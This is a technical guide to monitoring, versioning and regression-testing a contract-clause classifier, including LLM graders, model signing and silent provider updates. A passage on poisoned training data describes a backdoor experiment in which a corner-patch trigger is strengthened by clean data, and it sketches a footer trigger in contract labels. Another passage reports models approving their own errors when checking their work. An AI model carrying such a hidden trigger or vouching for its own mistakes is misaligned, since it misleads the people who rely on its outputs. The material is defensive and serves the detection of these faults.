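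A company can't monitor accuracy by waiting for missed clauses to come to light, because a dispute over exclusivity may start years after it signs the contract. Lafrance and colleagues also tested an alarm that received correct labels late. A one-week delay in the labels postponed the first alarm by about a week. With a one-month delay, no alarm came during the simulation, which covered about five weeks.

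### Detecting a fall in recall

The company therefore needs to keep running the elusion test it used before release, on a smaller scale. Suppose its lawyers read 200 random unflagged contracts each month, which takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each. If recall falls from 90% to 80%, the elusion rate rises from 0.53% to 1.06%, and the lawyers should expect to find about two misses a month instead of one.

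The company can learn very little from one month's result. The chance of finding no misses is 34% before the fall and still 12% after it. If the company raises an alarm whenever it finds four or more misses, it will raise a false alarm in 2% of normal months but detect the fall in only 17% of the months after it. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) makes the same point about false positives. A random sample that contains one false positive on average will contain none more than a third of the time.

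Combining several months of data gives a clearer answer but delays it. The last column applies if the fall in accuracy occurred at the start of the period.

| Period | Contracts read | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 200 | 4 misses | 2% | 17% |
| 3 months | 600 | 8 misses | 2% | 31% |
| 6 months | 1,200 | 12 misses | 3% | 62% |
| 12 months | 2,400 | 21 misses | 2% | 84% |

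With a sequential test, the company doesn't have to choose a period. In a cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), the company starts at zero, and each month it adds the number of misses and subtracts 1.5, which is roughly midway between the one miss it normally expects and the two it expects after the fall. It resets the total to zero if it drops below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 3. With 1, 3, 2 and 3 misses in successive months, the totals are 0, 1.5, 2 and 3.5, so the alarm comes in the fourth month, although no single month had four misses.

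This rule gives a false alarm about once every 41 months and takes an average of five months to detect the fall. The rule of four misses in one month gives a false alarm about once every 43 months and takes an average of six months. The gain is small, mainly because the lawyers see so few misses.

Choosing contracts by score helps more. In a normal month, the 86 highest-scoring of the 936 unflagged contracts contain 3.5 misses on average, and the other 850 contain 1.5. The lawyers can read all 86 and a random 114 of the rest, which keeps the total at 200. In the high-scoring group, they will find between three and four misses on average in a normal month, and about seven if recall falls and the new misses have similar scores to the old ones. An alarm set at eight misses in this group will go off in under 3% of normal months and in 40% of months after the fall in recall.

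If all the new misses have very low scores, as with the supplier's pricing schedule, the first group will show no change. The lawyers then depend on the random 114, where they normally find one miss every five months. Two misses in one month are a strong warning, because the chance of that is 2% in a normal month and 22% after this kind of fall. The company has to count the two groups separately, or the normal variation in the first will hide the few extra misses in the second.

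To estimate the elusion rate from such a sample, the company must also weight the results, as in the release test. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) gives a general form of this weighting for samples in which each item can have a different chance of selection.

Even large samples can miss small changes. In the study by Priye and colleagues, 2,000 checks detected a slight change in the right answers only 11.3% of the time.

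The company should keep a separate chart for each important category, as it kept separate scores in the release test, but more charts produce more false alarms. If it charts 41 categories, the number in *CUAD*, and each chart produces one false alarm every 41 months, the company will get about one a month. It can reduce false alarms by setting wider limits for the less important categories, though it will then notice problems there later.

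If the lawyers find only 60% of the missed clauses in the contracts they read, the expected counts fall from one and two to 0.6 and 1.3, and the change is harder to see. If a reviewer becomes careless, the classifier will also appear to improve, so the company should keep planting known errors in the sample.

### A language model as a second grader

A language model can read all 936 unflagged contracts for much less than a lawyer would charge. Suppose the company uses one to check each month's "no clause" outputs, and it finds 80% of the missed clauses but wrongly reports a clause in 1% of the other contracts. It marks about 13 contracts, of which four have a missed clause. If the company counted all 13 as misses, it would estimate an elusion rate of 1.4%, nearly three times the true figure.

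One correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the grader's known error rates:

true rate = (*g* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1),

where *g* is the share of contracts that the grader marks, *r* is its recall and *s* is the share of clause-free contracts that it correctly leaves unmarked. With *g* = 1.42%, *r* = 80% and *s* = 99%, the result is 0.53%, as it should be. But if the company wrongly estimates *s* at 98.5%, the result is below zero. For a rare clause, this method needs a far more exact figure for *s* than a few hundred labels can supply.

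Prediction-powered inference corrects the average error directly. The lawyers label a random sample that the grader has also read, and the company calculates

estimate = grader's rate on the unread contracts − (grader's rate on the sample − lawyers' rate on the sample).

If the grader marks 1.42% of contracts in both groups and the lawyers find the clause in 0.53% of the sample, the estimate is 1.42% − 0.89% = 0.53%. This estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the grader is, as long as the sample is random and the lawyers are right.

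The estimate is right on average but imprecise. With 200 contracts in the lawyers' sample and 736 unread, its standard error is 0.86 percentage points, compared with 0.52 using only the lawyers' labels. The grader makes the estimate worse because its false reports are more common than the misses it is supposed to count. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight. The best weight here is about 0.24, which reduces the standard error to 0.47. Without the grader, the lawyers could achieve the same precision by reading about 46 more contracts.

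Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on questions with more evenly divided answers in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and corrected the predictions with human labels for 10% of the comparisons. Without correction, in some cases none of the 90% confidence intervals from 1,000 repetitions contained the true value. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were roughly a third as wide as Rogan–Gladen intervals.

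*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels, and sets a minimum of 15 labelled items. Fifteen contracts would be far too few for the company, since even 200 contain only about one miss.

The company gains more by using the grader to choose which contracts lawyers read. Lawyers can read the 13 contracts it marks in just over three hours and find four of the month's five misses, as long as the grader and the classifier make different mistakes.

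### When grader and classifier make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers. Models also overestimated the accuracy of less accurate models they graded, especially those from the same provider.

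Adding graders helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If *k* judges have an average correlation *c* between their errors, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Using a different kind of software may not solve the problem either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors between language models and models built specifically to make decisions.

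Having a model check its own work is riskier still. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old code and then judged whether the new version behaved the same way. They approved 83 of their 262 errors. One model approved all of its errors and another approved none, so the company would have to test the specific model it wanted to use.

Suppose the company's grader also overlooks exclusivity clauses in pricing schedules. If the supplier's new template causes five more misses a month, the grader will mark no more contracts than before. The two systems will agree on nearly every contract, and the company may conclude from this that recall is stable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (November 2026) explains that methods which estimate errors from agreement between models fail here, because models that consistently make the same errors do not contradict each other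 when they are wrong.

Prediction-powered inference still gives an estimate that is right on average, because the lawyers' random sample includes the clauses that both systems miss. But the grader no longer makes that estimate more precise. The company therefore can't replace the random sample with a grader, however often the grader has been right.

### Staffing a normal month

The company can combine these methods. Its lawyers check the flags, then read the 86 unflagged contracts with the highest scores and 114 chosen at random from the rest. After that, they read any other contracts that the grader marks. A second lawyer rereads 20 contracts, including those on which the first lawyer and the grader disagree.

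| Task | Contracts | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check flags | 64 | 5 |
| Read the highest-scoring unflagged contracts | 86 | 22 |
| Read a random sample of the rest | 114 | 29 |
| Read other contracts marked by the grader | 8 | 2 |
| Second reading | 20 | 5 |
| Keep the charts and investigate errors | – | 8 |
| Total | | 71 |

This is a little under half of one lawyer's month. Excluding the time spent checking flags, it costs about $13,000 at $200 an hour. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the contracts the lawyers read contain about 4.7 of the month's five missed clauses. Even if the lawyers recognise only 60% of these, they find 2.8 clauses, which at $10,000 each are worth more than twice the cost. A company with 100 new contracts a month would find it simpler to have a lawyer read them all, which takes about 25 hours.

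### Responding to an alarm

The company should write down its control limits, meaning the counts that trigger an alarm, before monitoring starts. Otherwise, someone under pressure can explain away a bad month. It should also name one person who receives every alarm and has the authority to stop using the classifier for a category.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a procedure for monitoring a language model that grades explanations of recommendations. People label a new sample each week, and the grader's agreement with them has to stay within a band based on how much they disagree with one another. If it leaves the band, the operators adjust the grader's instructions, have a person approve the new version, and keep the old one in case they need to go back. The grader stayed within the band throughout a large online trial, but reading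 the weekly samples still repeatedly revealed types of error that the agreement scores did not show.

When an alarm goes off at the company, the owner first has a second lawyer reread the missed clauses. The lawyers may have started using a broader definition of exclusivity, in which case they need to settle the definition before anyone changes the classifier. The owner also checks the number of flags, since a rise in both flags and misses suggests the clause has become more common. Then the owner looks for something the misses have in common, such as a supplier, template, language or scanner.

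Suppose both misses in the random sample come from the supplier that moved its exclusivity clause into a pricing schedule. It has sent 15 contracts a month on the new template for four months, and about five of each 15 contain the clause. Lawyers start reading every contract from this supplier, which takes about four hours a month. They also read the 60 contracts the classifier has already processed, which takes 15 hours and should recover about 20 clauses, worth $200,000 to the company. To check whether the problem is limited to this supplier, they read 100 random unflagged contracts that other suppliers sent in the same four months, which takes another 25 hours. The owner also spends two extra days on the problem, so the month's total rises from 71 hours to about 131.

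If the owner finds no common cause within, say, ten working days, the company should suspend the category. The software then stops reporting "no exclusivity clause found", and lawyers read every new contract for exclusivity. This adds about 183 hours of work a month, which is more than one lawyer's full-time workload.

The contracts from the previous four months are a bigger problem. No one has read about 2,930 of them, and if the extra misses were spread among them, they would contain about 18 exclusivity clauses. Reading them all would take about 730 hours and cost $147,000, while leaving them unread would cost about $184,000 in expected disputes. Under the company's cost rule, the lawyers should read them, starting with those the company is about to rely on.

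The lawyers should choose the starting date for this review cautiously. The alarm rules take months to detect a fall in recall, so the date of the alarm is usually much too late. It is better to start from the date a new template or scanner first appeared. If nobody can identify such a date, the review should go back to the last period in which the samples gave good evidence of acceptable recall. The company should also tell anyone who relied on an earlier "no clause" answer that the answer is under review.

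The company can lift the suspension once a repaired classifier passes a new release test on recent contracts that were not used in the repair. It can then run the repaired classifier on the older contracts and have lawyers read any that it newly flags.

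## Versioning and checking the model, prompts and settings

Even rewording a prompt can make a new release test necessary, so the company has to know which version produced each answer and compare every new version with the one it replaces.

### One version number for everything that affects the output

The company numbers each release and records under that number every model artefact, or stored item that determines the output. The table shows what the record might contain if the company runs a prompted language model on its own machines.

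| Item | Entry for release 3.2 | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | OCR program 5.1, file hash 41d0… | Drop page 14, or turn deleted words into live text |
| Splitting | 20-page chunks, two pages of overlap | Cut a clause in two |
| Tokenizer | File hash c93a… | Break words into pieces the model did not learn |
| Weights | File hash b7e2… | Alter every score |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit | Shift scores, especially near a threshold |
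| Prompt and worked examples | Version 14, file hash 08f5… | Widen or narrow the category |
| Retrieval index (the store from which the software picks similar clauses to show the model) | Copy of 1 November 2026 | Put different clauses into the prompt |
| Category definitions | Version 6: a promise to buy 90% of supplies counts as exclusivity | Change the right answer |
| Settings | Temperature 0, step-by-step reasoning off | Change the answer or its format |
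| Thresholds | Flag at 20%, send to a lawyer at 0.5% | Move contracts from one pile to another |
| Software and hardware | Library versions, type of processor | Cause small rounding differences |
| Provider's model version | None, because the company runs the model itself | Replace the whole model |

The company files the sign-off from the release test under the same release number. Changing any entry, even a threshold, creates release 3.3.

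A change in numerical precision is easy to overlook because the model's name stays the same. Operators often use quantisation, which stores the model's weights in fewer bits, to save memory. *ContractEval* tested Qwen3 8B in its standard 16-bit form and in two compressed forms. The 8-bit form needs half the memory, but F1 fell from 0.530 to 0.491, and the share of clauses that the model wrongly reported as absent rose from 24.8% to 28.5%. That increase would mean about 18 more misses among the company's 500 exclusivity clauses. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the drop in F1 was much larger, from 0.540 to 0.307.

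The company's log of lawyers' decisions should also record the release. The next table shows an entry for the supply agreement with an exclusivity clause on page 14.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contract | SUP-04417, file hash 6ac9… |
| Processed | 12 November 2026, 10:42, release 3.2 |
| Text extraction | 22 of 22 pages |
| Highest-scoring passage | Page 14, score 4.3% |
| Result | Not flagged, sent to a lawyer |
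| Model's full output | Stored with the entry |
| Reviewer | A. Meyer, 16 minutes, did not see the classifier's result |
| Decision | Exclusivity clause on page 14 |

This entry shows that the software read page 14 and the model scored the clause too low, so the fault is in the model or the prompt, not the OCR. If the supplier later sends a revised draft, the hash of the contract shows which draft the classifier read. If release 3.2 turns out to be faulty, the company can search the log for every contract that release processed. The law may also require some of these records.

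### Checking that the files are the right ones

The release record is only useful if the files in use match it. The software can check this in four steps.

1. It calculates a cryptographic hash of each file. This is a short string of characters that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.
2. It checks a digital signature on the list of expected hashes. The person who approved the release signs the list with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. Without this step, an intruder who replaced the weights could replace the listed hash too.
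3. It repeats the comparison each time it loads the model, because someone may have changed a file since the last check.
4. If anything differs, it refuses to run and alerts the owner. New contracts wait or go to lawyers. The software shouldn't quietly switch to an older version, because the log would then show the wrong release.

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as data, so opening a malicious file can run an attacker's program. A signature shows only who signed the file, so a signed pickle file can still be unsafe. The safetensors format holds only the model's numbers and a description of their layout. The company should convert pickle files to safetensors on an isolated machine and use the converted copy, with its own hash.

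Companies that download models can use a shared signing system from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first version in April 2025. The system works with any model format. It writes a manifest that lists the path and hash of every file in the model (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*).

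By July 2026 the system was in use but incomplete. In OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), project lead Mihai Maruseac said that NVIDIA was signing the models on its hub and that the model-sharing site Kaggle was adding signatures on upload. Version 1.1 was out and 1.2 was due soon. Google (2025) aimed for machine-learning frameworks to sign and verify models without extra work by developers, but Maruseac still described automatic checks on loading as a future possibility. For now, the company has to build step 3 itself.

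A bill of materials for AI lists the components that went into a model, such as training datasets, the underlying model and software libraries. In the GitHub issue *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean distinguishes it from a signature, which covers integrity and origin, and from a provenance record, which describes how someone built the model. If the company discovers that one labeller misread the definition of exclusivity, the list shows which releases were trained on that person's labels. Maruseac hopes that software will eventually generate such lists from signed records, so that nobody has to reconstruct them from spreadsheets. Version 2 of the signing system is supposed to combine all these statements in one file, but in July its developers had not yet agreed on the format.

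### What a valid signature leaves open

The company's classifier finds 81% of exclusivity clauses in old scans, and signing it doesn't change that. A signature also can't reveal damage that occurred before signing. Maruseac mentions a case in which an intern sabotaged other interns' work by altering a saved copy of a model during training. Training then continued from the altered copy. A signature on the finished model would have been valid even though the model had been sabotaged.

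Poisoned training data, which someone has altered to teach the model a hidden behaviour, is harder to find. Examining each batch of labels before adding it to the training set may not be enough, because correctly labelled data can strengthen the hidden behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment with a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". After training on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the model mistook other digits with a patch for a 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the figure to 60.5%. The model almost never made this mistake when there was no patch.

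Their explanation is that the poisoned images alone don't show whether the label comes from the digit or the patch. The clean images rule out the digit, so the model learns to rely on the patch. They found the same pattern in language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

A contract classifier could in principle learn a similar rule. Suppose an outside firm labels every contract with a certain footer "no exclusivity clause", whatever its text. A model trained on that batch alone might show nothing unusual, but adding the company's own accurate labels could supply the contrast that teaches it to rely on the footer. Clarke and colleagues did not test contracts, and an attacker would need access to the labels. Reviewers should still test the finished model as well as the separate batches, and compare its misses by supplier, template and source of labels. A random test sample may contain too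 few contracts with the footer to reveal the rule.

### Models that run on a provider's servers

A company that uses a hosted model can hash its prompt, thresholds and OCR software, but not the model's weights. It has to rely on the model's name, and the model behind that name may change.

Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Anthropic used short aliases for its older models, but from generation 4.6 onwards each name refers to one fixed version, even if the name contains no date. Providers can also redirect requests for a model whose name includes a version number. Facchini (2026) reports in *Auditing a Moving Target* that Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash since 8 October 2026. Google announced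 this in its changelog, which a customer's software would not read.

A fixed model can also behave differently when the system around it changes. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model name, but according to Facchini the promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and Fable 5 returned with the same weights but a new safety filter. The same model can also differ between hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI published the numerical precision at which it ran the open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, which served the same weights, did not.

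Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in its published safety tests. The closest they found was Replicate, a hosting company that identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026) proposed signing every output together with the model version, but it was an individual draft with an expiry date of 2 October 2026, not a standard.

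Providers also retire models, sometimes with less notice than their own policies state. The table uses Facchini's comparison of policy and practice.

| Provider | Stated minimum notice | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months, ending 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |
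| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: no retirement before September 2027 |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no reason given for GPT-4.1. None of the contracts in the study guaranteed a stable model.

A classifier that the company fine-tuned on a provider's platform stops working when the provider retires the base model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same date as their base model, so a contract classifier built on GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027. The company could not then train a replacement on OpenAI's platform, because OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning to its remaining customers on 6 January. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI is also retiring prompts stored on its servers. A company should keep its own copy of every prompt, definition and labelled clause.

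### How often hosted models change

The best-known evidence on model updates dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites this as a change made without a new version. However, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study compared versions openly identified as different. The study shows that an update can break software that depends on the format of an answer, but it is weaker evidence of providers changing models secretly.

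To detect unannounced changes, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models for more than four months in 2025 and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary a little by chance, so they looked for a lasting shift in the average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. None affected OpenAI's 19 models, and 34 affected models with public weights, which other companies were hosting. To keep an open model fixed, a company therefore has to run the weights itself rather than rent the model from a host.

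Most of these changes remain unconfirmed. Two providers declined to give details and two did not reply. The method also can't show whether a change would affect a contract label. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

Facchini gave GPT-4.1 the same start-up investment decisions in September 2025 and September 2026, using the same dated model name and identical prompts. Together, the nine effects measured, such as the advantage for founders from elite universities, differed between the two dates by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005). That advantage shrank by about a fifth, although no single effect's change passed the strictest statistical test. A third run five weeks later closely matched the second.

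This is consistent with the absence of changes at OpenAI in 2025, because most of Facchini's year came later and a one-letter prompt may not reveal every change. But the 2025 run did not store the model name that the service returned, so Facchini can't fully prove which model answered. The company's log should record the model name requested, the name returned and the time of each request.

Faults on the provider's side can have similar effects. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in August 2025, including one that misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4.

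The company can watch for such changes by sending the hosted model the same 50 contracts every week. Many of them should have scores near the threshold, since a small shift will change those first. Suppose two of the 50 normally switch between flagged and unflagged each week. Nine would switch by chance less than once in 1,000 weeks, so if that happens, the company reruns its full regression test. If the provider returns probabilities, the company can add the one-letter test of Chauvin and colleagues, which would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

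### Different answers to the same contract

Some contracts get a different label when the model runs again, even if nothing has changed. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, but its answers can still vary. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the probabilities depend slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of other customers' requests the server is processing at the same time.

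Such a tiny difference matters only when two answers are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, at temperatures above zero, the effects on generated text were large for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those with probabilities near 0 or 1. *M-GATE* (2026) adds that reasoning models vary most, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning, and some do not accept temperature 0.

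Published estimates of how much accuracy changes between runs vary widely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy moved by more than ten percentage points between runs at temperature 0. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 succeeded about 96% of the time in each of three runs, although its individual answers differed. The four models that Yadav and Gurugubelli ran three times on *CUAD* also gave almost identical results each time. A short answer about a clear exclusivity clause should therefore be fairly stable, while a long chain of reasoning about a 90% purchase promise may not be.

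A company that runs its own model can get identical outputs by using software that keeps the order of calculation fixed. With a hosted model, the company can't reliably reproduce an old output, so it has to store each one when it first receives it. It should also run the old version twice, to see how much its outputs vary, before comparing it with a new one. If two runs of release 3.2 disagree on six contracts, six disagreements between releases 3.2 and 3.3 are little evidence that the new release behaves differently.

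### Comparing a new version with the old one

A regression test reruns a fixed set of labelled contracts to find answers that have become worse. Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping the test cases by risk, setting a pass mark for each group, and blocking the update if any group fails. They tried this by hand with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Tasks that required a strict output format changed much more between models than database and login functions did. The trial was too small to measure how often this happens, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also found a change that an overall score would have missed, because it affected only a few kinds of behaviour.

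Suppose the company has a random sample of 2,000 labelled contracts, of which 100 contain an exclusivity clause. It runs releases 3.2 and 3.3 on all 2,000 contracts.

| | Clause present | Clause absent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both releases right | 81 | 1,858 | 1,939 |
| Only the old release right | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Only the new release right | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Both wrong | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

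Accuracy rises from 97.6% to 98.6%. McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. It ignores the contracts on which both releases were right or both were wrong, because these don't favour either. If the releases were equally good, each remaining contract would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

where *b* is the number that only the old release got right and *c* the number that only the new one got right. Here it is (13 − 33)² / 46, or 8.7. Chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time and a value of 8.7 about 0.3% of the time, so the rise in accuracy is probably real.

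The new release is still worse for the company. It finds 84 of the 100 clauses, while the old one found 90. Over the whole portfolio, it would miss 30 more clauses, at an average cost of $300,000, but the lawyers would have 130 fewer false flags to check, which would save about 11 hours, or $2,200.

The old release found the clause in nine contracts where the new one missed it, and the new one found it in three where the old one missed it. With so few disagreements, it is better to use the exact version of McNemar's test, which treats each one as a coin toss. A split at least this uneven has a 15% chance of occurring in 12 tosses, so the test doesn't prove that recall has fallen. The approximate 95% interval for the change in recall runs from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 13. A company that blocked only updates with a statistically significant loss would let this one through.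 It should instead require evidence that any loss is smaller than a limit it has set beforehand.

The company can get that evidence with little extra review, because the test needs labels only for contracts on which the releases disagree. It runs the new release on all 10,000 contracts. If the sample is typical, the new release drops 195 of the old flags and adds 35. The lawyers have already checked the dropped flags and found that 45 were correct. They now check the 35 new ones, which takes about three hours, and find 15 exclusivity clauses. A split of 45 to 15 gives a statistic of 15, and a value that high would occur by chance in about one in 10,000 comparisons. The test is valid only if the new release did not learn from those contracts and nobody adjusted its prompt to them.

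The company must count both the clauses that only the old release found and those that only the new one found. If it tested the new release only on clauses that the old one had found, the old release would automatically score 100% and the new one could not score higher.

The new model may have missed the 45 clauses because the 20% threshold, which suited the old model, is too high for it. New models often produce scores in a different range. Lowering the threshold might recover most of the clauses and still produce fewer false flags than the old model did. The company would need to confirm the new threshold on other contracts.

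### Shadow run, limited release and rollback

A release that passes can next go through a shadow run, in which it processes incoming contracts alongside the old release but nobody acts on its output. In a month with 1,000 contracts, releases like the two in the example would disagree on about 23. Lawyers already check the old release's flags, so they would have only three or four extra contracts to read. One month gives too few clauses for a useful test of recall, but it can reveal problems that don't show up with stored test files, such as trouble with a new scanner's output, slow responses or answers in a format that the company's software can't read.

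The company can then use the new release for a small share of the work, such as the 100 contracts a month that one office sends. About five of them will contain an exclusivity clause, which is again too few to measure recall. But a lawyer can read all 100 for exclusivity in 25 hours and has a good chance of finding the clauses the new release misses. The company should start with contracts where a mistake would do little harm.

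Rollback means returning to the old release. To make this possible, the company keeps every file in the old release record and occasionally checks that the old release still runs. It also decides in advance what will trigger a rollback and who can order it. A rollback doesn't correct the answers the faulty release already gave. If the faulty release processed 500 contracts in two weeks, the company finds them in the log, runs the old release on them, and has lawyers read any new flags.

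With a hosted model, the old version may no longer be available. A company that moves from GPT-4.1 to another model in early January 2027 will have only a few days to switch back. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* advises customers to test replacements well before the retirement date. Labelling a fresh sample of 2,780 contracts takes 1,390 hours, which would occupy about four lawyers full time if the company had 60 days' notice. Reusing the existing labels and reading only the disagreements is much faster. The company should also keep a second model tested and ready, preferably from another provider, in case its main one becomes unavailable without notice.

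### Updating often or freezing a version

Frequent updates bring better models and fixes. The errors reported in earlier tests often came from models that are now out of date, so a company that never updates may keep missing clauses that a newer model would find. But every update needs testing, and the new release can miss clauses that the old one found.

Whether an update is worthwhile depends on what it improves. Suppose testing and installing one takes 40 hours and costs $8,000. An update that finds one more exclusivity clause a month saves $10,000 a month and pays for itself in the first month. An update that only removes 13 false flags a month saves about an hour of a lawyer's time each month and takes about three years to pay for itself.

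Small losses can also add up. If five updates each lower recall by two percentage points, a drop too small for most tests to detect, recall falls from 90% to 80%. The company should therefore compare each new release with both the previous release and the last one that passed a full release test.

Freezing a version keeps the test results relevant for longer, but it doesn't protect against changes in the contracts, and it leaves security faults in place. If the OCR program has a flaw that lets a malicious file take over the computer, the company has to update the program even if the update doesn't improve accuracy, and then rerun the regression test. With a hosted model, the customer can't be certain that the version stays frozen. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, not only at fixed intervals, but the customer can do this only if it finds out about the change.

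Freezing the model, prompts and settings is usually the better choice for a single acquisition, where lawyers review one data room over a few weeks. All the contracts get the same treatment, and the seller is unlikely to change its templates during the review. For a portfolio that grows by 1,000 contracts a month, the company could plan two updates a year and allow earlier ones after a monitoring alarm, a notice that the model will be retired, or a security fault. If the company needs to keep one version for several years, it should run the model on its own machines.

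## What law, professional rules and standards require

The tests, logs and version records described so far help the company even when not required. Law or professional rules also require some of them, depending on who uses the classifier and for what. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum recall for a contract classifier.

| Rule | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Binding law | Apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses relevant here |
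| EU AI Act: duty to support staff's knowledge of AI | Binding law | Applies now |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Binding state law | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Conduct rules of US states and of the English solicitors' regulator | Binding on lawyers | Apply now |
| American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 | Professional guidance | Issued in July 2024, advisory |
| US guidance on model risk at banks | Supervisory guidance | New version since April 2026 |
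| ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Voluntary standards | First published in 2023 and 2022 |

### Lawyers in the United States

US lawyers must follow the conduct rules of the state that licensed them. Most states base their rules on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary professional body whose ethics opinions are influential but not binding. Formal Opinion 512, the ABA's main opinion on generative AI, covers prompted language models. It does not cover trained classifiers that only produce scores, but lawyers have the same duties of competence and supervision when they use them.

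Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In one example close to the company's problem, a lawyer uses a generative tool to review and summarise many long contracts. The lawyer would not necessarily have to read all of them to verify the results if he or she had already tested the tool on a smaller subset by reading those contracts, comparing them with the tool's summaries and finding the summaries accurate.

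The example doesn't specify how many contracts the lawyer has to read or how accurate the summaries must be. Both matter for rare clauses. If 5% of contracts contain an exclusivity clause, a random subset of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none, and a classifier that never flags the clause would then pass. With 59 contracts the chance falls to 5%, but that is only enough to rule out a classifier that never flags the clause. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, the company would need about 580 random contracts and no misses.

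Under the opinion, a tool designed for legal work may also need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's past experience with it gives good reason to rely on it. Experience is a better reason to rely on a tool than its design, because Tekin's model was built specifically to find contract clauses and still produced a great many false positives. But past experience counts for less once the provider has changed the model.

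The opinion also requires a lawyer to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer must consult the client if the tool's output will influence a significant decision in the matter. A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for the time actually worked, including time spent checking the output.

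State bodies have since issued their own guidance. In Opinion 705 (February 2025), the ethics committee for the State Bar of Texas also tells lawyers to understand the tool, protect confidential information and verify what it produces.

### Solicitors in England and Wales

The Solicitors Regulation Authority's conduct code requires solicitors in England and Wales to provide a competent service, keep clients' affairs confidential and supervise work done for clients. They remain accountable for work they carry out through others and must be able to justify their decisions. The code has no rule on how many of a tool's outputs a solicitor must read.

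In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts. The SRA first sought reassurance about how the firm would check the quality of its work, and it holds named solicitors accountable for what the system produces. A firm that classifies contracts with AI should expect similar questions.

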